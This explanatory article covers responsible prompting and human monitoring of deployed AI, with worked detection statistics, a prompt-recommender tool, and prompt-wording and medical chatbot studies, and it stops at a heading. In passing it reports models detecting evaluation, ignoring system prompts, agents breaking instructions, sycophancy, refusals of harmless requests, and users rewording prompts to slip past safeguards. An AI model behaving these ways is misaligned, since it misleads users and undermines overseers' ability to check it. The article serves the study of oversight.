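# Responsible prompting and human monitoring of deployed AI models

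## How prompting and human monitoring are meant to prevent harm

Companies, public bodies and individuals now use AI models for tasks from drafting letters to running software, but the models still make mistakes, repeat prejudices and sometimes help people do harm. Advice to users and organisations often includes two safeguards. Responsible prompting means wording a request so that the answer is less likely to be false, unfair or harmful. Human monitoring means having people watch what a system produces or does and step in when something goes wrong. Neither requires access to the model's internals, and an organisation can start both on the day a system goes into use.

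Testing before release cannot replace careful prompting and human monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model may also respond differently to the same input at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

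### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical example shows where each safeguard applies. A chain of hardware shops has an assistant on its website that runs on a language model rented from an AI developer. The developer is the provider, the company that develops the model or system. The chain is the deployer, the company that uses it in its own work or product. A firm that runs a chatbot on its own model is both. A customer asks the assistant whether he can pour bleach down a drain after a drain cleaner has failed to clear it. Some drain cleaners are strong acids, and bleach mixed with acid gives off chlorine gas.

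Before the customer writes anything, the chain has given the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tell it to keep to questions about household products, never recommend combining chemicals, and send anyone who feels ill to the emergency services. The chain is responsible for that text. A good instruction applies to every conversation, but the prompt covers only the dangers that somebody at the chain thought of. The model processes the instructions as text, along with the rest of the conversation, and sometimes produces an answer that contradicts them.

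The customer then types the user prompt. "Can I use bleach now?" leaves out the drain cleaner already in the drain, which the answer depends on. A more useful prompt would name the drain cleaner, state when it was poured and ask what could go wrong. Careful wording can prevent errors that come from missing context or from a question that presupposes its answer. But the customer has to know which facts matter, and a customer who knew about acids and bleach would have little need to ask. Careful wording also doesn't protect against a person who wants the harmful answer.

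The provider is responsible for the model itself, whose training may lead it to warn about chlorine without being asked or to refuse a dangerous request. One or more classifiers, which are automated filters, also sort prompts, outputs or actions into allowed and suspect. Either company may run them. A classifier can check every message almost instantly and hold back whatever resembles the harmful examples it was trained on. It can miss a polite, plausible answer that is wrong about one product if that answer doesn't resemble those examples.

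If the classifier flags the draft, and the chain has arranged for an employee to read flagged drafts before customers receive them, an employee who knows the products can stop the bad answer. If nobody reads the draft, or the classifier doesn't flag it, the customer gets it. Staff at the chain or the provider can still find the bad answer later by reviewing logs or flagged conversations. That is too late for this customer, but it can lead the chain to rewrite its system prompt, or the provider to retrain its classifier, before the next customer asks.

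Splitting the work this way leaves each party with only part of the knowledge. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research on transparency, note that a developer does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. The chain, in turn, cannot see how the developer trained the model. Participants at the workshops that the NIST report draws on asked more than once who should do the monitoring, and the report lists the question as open.

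### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

A human in the loop must approve or edit an output before it takes effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hospital where doctors must approve, and can change, the treatment plans proposed by an imaginary tool called DocBot before they reach patients. This review causes delay, and people who approve one item after another tend to look less closely at each, a decline known as approval fatigue.

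A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. Operators in the control rooms of chemical plants have long worked this way. Automatic controls keep temperature and pressure steady, and the operator intervenes if they fail. The arrangement suits an agent, an AI system that takes many steps using tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. But the agent can cause harm if the human doesn't step in quickly enough.

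People who review conversations after the fact can take time over each one and may spot a pattern that no single conversation reveals, such as one person trying the same trick in twenty different wordings. This kind of review can cover a very large service because users don't have to wait for it, but it can only prevent future harm. It also requires somebody to read what users wrote, which some of them believed was private. One participant in the NIST workshops described the difficulty as balancing user privacy and system transparency.

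Whatever the monitor's position, the task has two parts: detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make this division in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where they define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks otherwise associated with using the system. A reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, have the knowledge and time to judge it, and have the authority to stop it. An evening temp at the hardware chain might sense that the bleach answer is odd without knowing which drain cleaners are acids. A chemist would know, but could not judge the answer properly with only ten seconds to review it. Neither could stop the answer if the only button on the screen sends a comment to another department.

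A human monitor's lack of authority is easy to overlook because it isn't visible from outside. According to In-Mind, if the doctor cannot change DocBot's decisions, patients trust the machine more for no good reason, because they wrongly believe a human can correct it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's own data protection authority, similarly says that adding a human to automated decision-making does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system. Even so, European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) compares the draft of that law with its own analysis of what makes oversight effective.

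### Catching errors: sensitivity, readiness and the base rate

Langer and colleagues analyse detection using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's sensitivity and their criterion, or response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before objecting. If two reviewers are equally sensitive but one objects to anything doubtful and the other only to blatant cases, the first will stop more harmful outputs but also block more harmless ones. Telling reviewers to be stricter changes their criterion, but raising their sensitivity requires better training, more information or more time.

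Each judgement has one of four outcomes. A harmful output that the reviewer flags is a hit, and one that passes is a miss. A harmless output that the reviewer flags is a false alarm, and one that passes is a correct rejection (the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong). The catch rate *H* is the share of harmful items flagged, the miss rate is 1 − *H*, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless items flagged. If *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, then

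sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *c* means more reluctance to object. The same measures apply to a classifier. For example, a hypothetical service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of reviewed items that are harmful) is 0.1%. The classifier has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

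| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful outputs | 900 hits | 100 misses |
| 999,000 harmless outputs | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correct rejections |

The classifier sends 10,890 outputs to human reviewers, of which 900, about 8%, are harmful. The share is low because the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, which vastly outnumber harmful ones. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful outputs they receive, they stop 720 of the original 1,000. The other 280 get through, 100 because the classifier missed them and 180 because reviewers approved them. At 60 flags an hour, the review takes about 180 hours, or about four and a half weeks for one full-time employee. If reviewers also reject one in twenty of the harmless outputs they see, they block about 500 good answers.

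On these figures, the arrangement is well worth having. It stops nearly three quarters of the harm and takes about fifteen minutes of human work for each harmful output stopped. Reading all million outputs at the same speed would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of work.

Catching more harmful outputs soon requires much more review time. Suppose the deployer keeps the same classifier, with the same sensitivity, and lowers its threshold until it flags 5% of harmless outputs. By the formula above, the catch rate rises to about 97.5%. Reviewers receive roughly 50,900 flagged outputs, fewer than 2% of them harmful, and stop 780 harmful outputs instead of 720. Stopping those 60 additional outputs takes about 670 more hours of review, or about eleven hours each.

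A better model exposes the public to less harm but leaves reviewers with almost as many outputs to check. If harmful outputs fall from 1,000 to 100 in a million, the original classifier still raises more than 10,000 flags, because nearly all of its flags were already false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flags now marks a harmful output. The calculation also assumes that reviewers still recognise 80% of the real cases however rare these become, and there is a good deal of evidence against that.

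### Why people miss rare faults

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is hard to train away because a reviewer who has seen DocBot get the last fifty plans right has some grounds for accepting the fifty-first. In-Mind reports from published research that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and that they have more trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as systems improve. In the article's example, DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. A doctor who overrides DocBot whenever she disagrees is right 80% of the time, while one who never overrides it is right 90% of the time but adds nothing. Her review improves on DocBot's accuracy only if she can tell which disagreements to act on, which is a separate skill from diagnosis.

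The article concludes that human involvement tends to lower the accuracy of AI-based decisions, although it cites promising cases in which overseers reduced the risk. Average accuracy is not quite the right measure for a safeguard, however, because a reviewer could lower it by introducing errors into several harmless answers and still prevent serious harm by stopping one that would have poisoned somebody.

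Long before language models existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why it is hard for people to monitor automatic systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft, where designers who saw the human operator as unreliable would automate whatever they could and leave the operator the remaining tasks, including watching the automatic system. Citing studies of vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring a log does not solve the problem either, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

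Bainbridge's more serious irony is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its decisions. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and more quickly, the operator cannot check each step in real time and can only assess whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator can base that assessment on. Bainbridge writes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

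Stepping in is no easier. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may have lost them after years of watching. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who has to act at once has little of this knowledge. Bainbridge saw no role for the human in failures that unfold within seconds. A process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

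How much of this applies to AI models depends on the form of monitoring. A person watching an agent run commands is in a similar position to the plant operator. A reviewer of flagged chatbot answers isn't controlling a running process and gets a new item every minute, so the half-hour limit on passive watching applies less directly. Bainbridge also held that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a language model's failures are often hard to notice, since a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. Her remedies still make sense. She recommended giving operators regular practice at doing the work themselves, and having the machine make decisions by methods and at a rate that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She added that the most successful systems, which seldom need help, may require the largest investment in training people.

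People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can take as long as they like over each item. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also decided much sooner that an image contained none. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) still cites these error rates to introduce the subject.

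Professionals show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of fourteen radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same hundred images in a single laboratory session, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. Half the cases in that session were positive. Applying the formulas above to the pooled error rates gives the expected change in criterion, from −0.28 in the laboratory to +0.16 in the clinic, but also a drop in sensitivity from about 1.8 to 1.4. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not have been the only cause. As Evans and colleagues argue, though, one would expect radiologists to try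 harder with what they took to be real patients.

Detection rates fall further when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The invented service above has a base rate of 0.1%, so a classifier that raises the share of harmful items to 8% may help reviewers catch more of the harmful items they see, as well as saving them hours.

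Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted very far towards answering "nothing there", by about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. The cause matters for review teams because breaks and shorter shifts should help reviewers whose minds wander, but would do little for reviewers who have reasonably concluded that the next item is almost certainly fine.

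All of these experiments used pictures, whereas reviewers of AI outputs mostly read text and decide whether it belongs to a category such as "harmful". Caruso and colleagues describe research in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they began to include milder cases in it. With feedback after every judgement, they instead became more reluctant to place items in it. A reviewer of chatbot answers who never learns how past decisions turned out might therefore become stricter over time, with more false alarms and fewer misses. The 30% figure may not hold for such work.

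Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results; *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as particularly stubborn. In some experiments, a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets for a while afterwards. False feedback that exaggerates people's misses can do the same, but an employer would have to deceive its staff to use it. More practically, Evans and colleagues suggest that their study's method, inserting cases whose true answer is known, could become a routine audit. Without such an audit, a company that reviews AI outputs can count the harm its reviewers stop but has no direct count of what they let through.

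### What organisations monitor in practice

Once a system is in use, organisations do more than read its outputs for harm. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from industry, universities, civil society and US federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds. Functionality monitoring checks that the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that the service runs consistently across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system and the quality of what they get. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and other rules, and monitoring of large-scale impacts covers whether the system benefits people overall. Several of these could detect the bleach answer, as a fault in function, a poor customer experience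 or a breach of safety rules.

Much of this work can be automated. According to the report, organisations want this because human review is expensive, its cost grows with the number of users, and qualified reviewers are hard to hire. People may also be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, according to one of the papers the report covers. Asking customers to report problems shifts the work onto them, and participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were already unhappy. But automated monitoring often lacks a reliable record of correct answers to score outputs against, and the report leaves open how to balance it with human checking.

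Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also said it was often unclear what an organisation planned to do once its monitoring had found something, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

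## A tool that recommends safer prompts

A better prompt can prevent an error before a reviewer has to catch it, but most people get no help while writing one. Researchers at IBM have built a free, open-source tool that suggests sentences to add and marks sentences to delete as a person types. The person accepts or ignores each suggestion before the prompt goes to the model. *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?* (De Santana, Berger and colleagues, 2025) defines responsible prompting broadly, to include promoting good practice and thinking ahead about who might be affected, as well as avoiding harm. The tool therefore recommends values such as transparency and also flags harmful requests.

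### How the recommender works

The tool described in *A Framework for Lightweight Responsible Prompting Recommendation* (Machado, Berger and colleagues, 2025) draws on a file of more than 2,000 sentences. The researchers collected some of them and wrote others or generated them with a language model and then edited them. The positive sentences express values such as trust or fairness, and the harmful ones come from two public collections of prompts meant to make models misbehave. The researchers grouped the sentences into clusters, one for each value or harm. To choose the values, they interviewed ten IT professionals who work on language models at their own institution. The researchers acknowledge that no list of values can be complete and that theirs may favour what its makers care about.

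A small model called a sentence transformer turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them in the default version) that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool measures the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Sentences whose vectors point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated sentences score near 0. To save time, the tool first compares the user's sentence with the average vector of each cluster, then compares it with individual sentences only in clusters that score above about 0.3.

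For additions, the tool uses only the last sentence the user typed, because it is trying to suggest the next one. It proposes up to five positive sentences that score between 0.3 and 0.6. Anything lower is probably irrelevant, and anything higher probably repeats what the user has already written. For removals, it checks every sentence in the prompt and marks those that score above 0.5 against a known harmful sentence. The process takes less than a second.

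In one of the researchers' test prompts, the user tells the model to act as an experienced IT consultant, states that sales must rise by 15%, and asks for ways to gain clients' trust "even if they are sneaky, illegal, or borderline unethical". The tool splits the prompt into three sentences and turns each into a vector. The third lies close enough to several positive clusters that the tool suggests five additions, including "Be transparent in your business practices", filed under trust. The tool also compares all three sentences with the harmful clusters. The third scores above 0.5 against a sentence in the cluster "falsification and misinformation", so the tool marks it for deletion.

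If the user accepts both changes, the model receives a role, a sales target and an instruction to be transparent, but no request, because the deleted sentence contained the task as well as the offending phrase. If the user accepts only the addition, they ask the model for both transparency and sneaky methods. One of the language models that de Santana and colleagues compared with the tool suggested cutting only the phrase, which would have left a usable prompt. The researchers plan to add word-level suggestions to the tool.

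Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to intention. A request to list people to include in a meeting differs by one word from a request to list people to exclude. The tool can recommend only sentences from its file, so it cannot supply missing facts, and users often leave out the most important ones. It could suggest that the customer with the blocked drain ask for accurate information, but it could not add that he had already poured in an acid.

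### How good the recommendations are

The researchers tested the tool on 40 prompts that colleagues had written to be difficult. Three members of the team judged each recommendation and settled disagreements by discussion. The published rates imply that the tool recommended suitable additions for 13 prompts, unsuitable ones for 4, and none for 14 that needed one. It flagged three of the nine prompts that contained something harmful and raised no false alarms.

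Even that result depends on a generous judgement about one of the three flagged prompts, which asked for code to identify fake emails and so prevent phishing. Machado and colleagues concede that the request looks harmless, though a fraudster might make it under a cover story. Anyone who takes it at face value would count two catches out of eight and one false alarm.

De Santana and colleagues also gave the 40 prompts to five small language models, with instructions to recommend additions and removals in the same way. Two of these models had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, for the task. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of recommendations that were suitable) with recall (the share of necessary recommendations that the system made).

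| System | F1, additions | F1, removals | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM recommender | 0.59 | 0.50 | 29 |
| Granite 13B | 0.66 | 0.10 | 549 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1,139 |
| Merlinite 7B | 0.31 | 0.00 | 120 |
| Merlinite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.00 | 36 |
| Granite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.16 | 166 |

The models without extra training often carried out the prompt instead of improving it, or invented new prompts and recommended changes to those. Llama's answers would take nearly five minutes to read, which is far too long for advice meant to be used while typing. The fine-tuned models did best on additions, but they had an advantage because the team had used the same 40 prompts to create their training examples. No system was good at finding harmful sentences. All five models are small and old by current standards, and de Santana and colleagues thought larger ones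 might do better.

### What users thought, and what nobody counted

In *Responsible Prompting Recommendation*, Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025) report on 20 sessions in which IT professionals tried the tool. They conclude that it could help people new to prompting and raise awareness of responsible AI. They also recommend that suggestions stay close to what the user has written while covering a variety of values.

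Machado and colleagues describe the experiment more briefly. Five research and data scientists with experience of prompting each edited a prompt with deliberately harmful content, then a second prompt closer to their own work, and compared a language model's output before and after the edits. The participants liked seeing where a new sentence would go, and gave the tool an average usability score of 68 out of 100, which is about typical for software. But four of the five thought the revised prompt had not produced a better answer. When one participant added a sentence about trust, the tool recommended deleting it as an example of "opaqueness".

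Participants also found the additions more useful than the removals. "People don't like to be told when they are doing something wrong," one explained. This preference is a problem for a safety tool because only the removals deal directly with harmful requests.

None of these results shows that the tool reduces harm. The raters judged recommendations, and the participants judged the tool and the usefulness of the answers. De Santana and colleagues write that prompts containing such values tend to produce more responsible outputs, and cite the study with 20 sessions, but the conclusions in that study's abstract are about guidance and awareness. *Responsible Prompting Recommendation in Multi-Turn Interaction with LLMs* (de Santana, Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version for longer conversations, which has more than 2,500 sentences, but reports no study of human participants.

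Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State built a similar prompt-coaching tool for image generators. According to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems*, it helped people recognise bias and write prompts for more inclusive pictures. A fairly simple way to test the IBM tool directly would be to send a model each prompt with and without the recommended changes, then ask raters who don't know which is which to count the harmful answers.

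### Whether wording changes the answer

Other researchers have tested their own prompt wording by measuring models' outputs directly. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease. They gave the cases to six models, including GPT-4o, and counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real. With ordinary settings, this happened in 66% of cases on average. When the researchers added a prompt telling the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty, the rate fell to 44%. GPT-4o improved most, from 53% to 23%. Making the output less random by setting the temperature parameter to zero brought no significant improvement.

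*New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), a follow-up on GPT-5, found that without the cautionary prompt, the newer model accepted the invented detail in 65% of cases, more often than GPT-4o. With the prompt, the rate fell to about 8%. So wording can have a very large effect, and a newer model may depend on it more. However, the cases were artificial, and every one contained a falsehood. In a real clinic most details are true, and a model told to be sceptical might also doubt a genuine but rare diagnosis.

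A prompt that works in a simple test can be less effective in a realistic setting, so relying on the simple test alone can be misleading. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the names on the CVs to suggest different races and genders. In a bare version of the task, instructions not to discriminate kept bias very low. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same kind of anti-bias instructions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The effect appeared in commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and in several open ones.

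Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found the directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them, which usually brought the difference below 1%. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial provider's customers don't normally have. Developers have since released newer models, and the exact percentages may not apply to them.

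Phrasing also affects how readily a model agrees with its user. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, compared questions with statements that expressed the same content at different levels of confidence. Models were more sycophantic, meaning that they favoured the user's view over a critical answer, when the user made a statement instead of asking a question. Sycophancy also increased as the user sounded more certain. Telling the model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Users can apply this finding by asking whether a plan is sound instead of saying that it is.

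Removing personal details from a prompt, as privacy advice often recommends, can make the answer worse. In *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs*, Staddon and Oprea describe a complaint about a suspected scam, sent to a US consumer agency, that had 17% of its characters blacked out. GPT-4 and Gemini both failed to recognise a possible scam, although signs of one remained in the text. A user who follows the privacy advice may therefore miss the warning they were asking for. Staddon and Oprea call for research into alternatives to removing details, such as replacing them with invented or more general ones.

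### The case for prompting

On this evidence, prompting is worth using even though it is unreliable. A cautionary sentence takes almost no effort to add. A hospital that read about the trial with invented details could add one to its system that afternoon, without waiting for the provider to retrain the model. In the trial, that sentence removed a third of the errors, and preventing errors leaves fewer for a tired reviewer to miss. A deployer can also put the sentence in the system prompt, so users don't need to know about it.

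Prompting also works with any model, so a company that changes provider can keep its prompts, although it should test them again. AI Alliance's *Responsible prompting*, the IBM project's page at an industry and research consortium, emphasises this compatibility and notes that writing good prompts otherwise takes specialised knowledge. Staddon and Oprea argue more generally that most alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend, concentrates on how developers build them. Errors will remain and social norms will keep changing after release, so users need ways to protect themselves.

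### Morris's objection

Meredith Ringel Morris, who studies human–AI interaction at Google DeepMind, thinks the field should phase out prompting as soon as possible. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), she argues that prompts only look like natural language. A colleague will normally do the same thing if a request is reworded without changing its meaning, but a model may produce something quite different. Users therefore have to learn by trial and error which wordings work, while the interface leads them to believe they are simply talking. Morris also sees a risk for experts, because products and research findings that depend on particular wordings are fragile.

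Other interface designers have similar complaints. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* describes long, careful prompts as tiring to write and their effects as hard to predict. *PromptHelper* (2026), which presents a tool for creative work, starts by observing that with a single text box, users must produce variations, remember earlier attempts and work out what made the difference themselves.

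The IBM recommender addresses part of this objection, because users can click on a value such as "fairness" instead of writing a sentence. But the model still receives a prompt and may respond to it unpredictably. The hiring experiment supports Morris's warning to experts, since an instruction that passed one test failed when the surrounding text changed. Her argument is a weaker reason to stop giving advice on wording now, because most chatbots still have a text box, and people who have to use one benefit from knowing that a neutral question gets a more critical answer than a confident statement.

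### Users who want the harmful answer

All of this advice depends on the user preferring a safe answer. Somebody who wants help with a fraud has no reason to accept a recommended deletion, and the IBM tool doesn't change the prompt without the user's consent. They can also skip the tool and write to the model directly.

The tool might even help them get past a model's safeguards. It shows which sentence resembles a known harmful one and names the kind of harm, so a user can reword the sentence until the mark disappears. The code and the file of sentences are public, so anyone can practise in private. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the system to learn to word requests this way, which they call "prompt hacking". Their main response is to keep the project open so that others can add new harmful sentences as they appear.

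Making the deletions compulsory would turn the recommender into a weak classifier, since it missed six of the nine harmful prompts in its own test. A stricter threshold would catch more harmful prompts, but it would also block more people like the security engineer who wanted to prevent phishing. Staddon and Oprea note that models already refuse some harmless requests, and that users get little guidance on how to avoid these refusals.

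A provider or deployer can restrain a determined user only with controls that the user cannot edit, such as the model's training, a classifier on its outputs or a person with the authority to close an account. The user cannot edit the system prompt either, but the model may not follow it, just as agents have broken explicit instructions. A company can also weaken the prompt with a careless change.

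## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may not know which facts to include, like the customer with the blocked drain. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) cites surveys in which about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. The paper's own experiment, run from Oxford, measured whether a chatbot helps people work out what is wrong and where to go for care.

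### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios gave symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and included irrelevant details so that readers had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

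Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers marked the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

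The researchers also gave each model the complete scenario and asked it the same two questions, which in effect tested an ideal prompt.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
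| Right level of care: model given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right level of care: participant's final answer | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of that group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

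The gap between the models' scores and the participants' comes partly from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. Even participants who used the ideal prompt, typing in every fact, and followed the model's advice would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than two cases out of five.

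### Where the answers went wrong

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. More than half of the drop therefore came after a model had already suggested a relevant condition. A fuller prompt directly addresses only the drop from 95% to 69%.

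Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted *New York Times* article. Other participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they could get.

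The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

News coverage focused on two participants who described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words and got opposite advice. The model told the person with the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the person with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a darkened room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, attributes the difference to phrasing. But in a note to the transcripts, Bean and colleagues add that only the first person said the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning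 sign for this kind of bleeding, so a doctor would not have treated the two messages as equivalent. The second person had no particular reason to know that this detail mattered, but GPT-4o could have asked about it. Even without it, the advice to lie down was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Participants had as much trouble judging the suggestions as supplying the facts. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident. A few participants did better. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant redirected it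 and reached the right conclusion. Another deliberately held back information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested.

### One exchange with a 2026 chatbot

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, print a complete reply that ChatGPT gave in July 2026. The user wrote that they were throwing up and felt sick, and thought it might be food poisoning. ChatGPT agreed that this was possible, named some other causes and listed the usual symptoms. It advised small sips of fluid, bland food later on, and rest at home. It then listed reasons to seek urgent care that day, including blood in the vomit and "significant underlying medical conditions". It waited until the end to ask four questions, one of which was about age and major medical conditions.

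Hua and colleagues then imagine the patient answering that he has a "sugar problem", has skipped an insulin injection, has abdominal pain and is breathing strangely. These facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days or less. The chatbot's reply contained no obvious falsehood, and its list of reasons to seek care covered his case. But a sick person might stop reading at the advice about toast and bananas, or might not think of a "sugar problem" as a significant medical condition.

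To find out how common this pattern is, the researchers wrote four cases that begin with a harmless-sounding or vague message and ran them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to ask the most important questions first, correct any dangerous plan, and direct the patient to the right level of care. With this prompt, none of the 12 first replies gave premature advice. But in the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the prompt. The researchers ran each combination only once and chose cases likely to expose the problem, so the counts do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

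### What users can be expected to know

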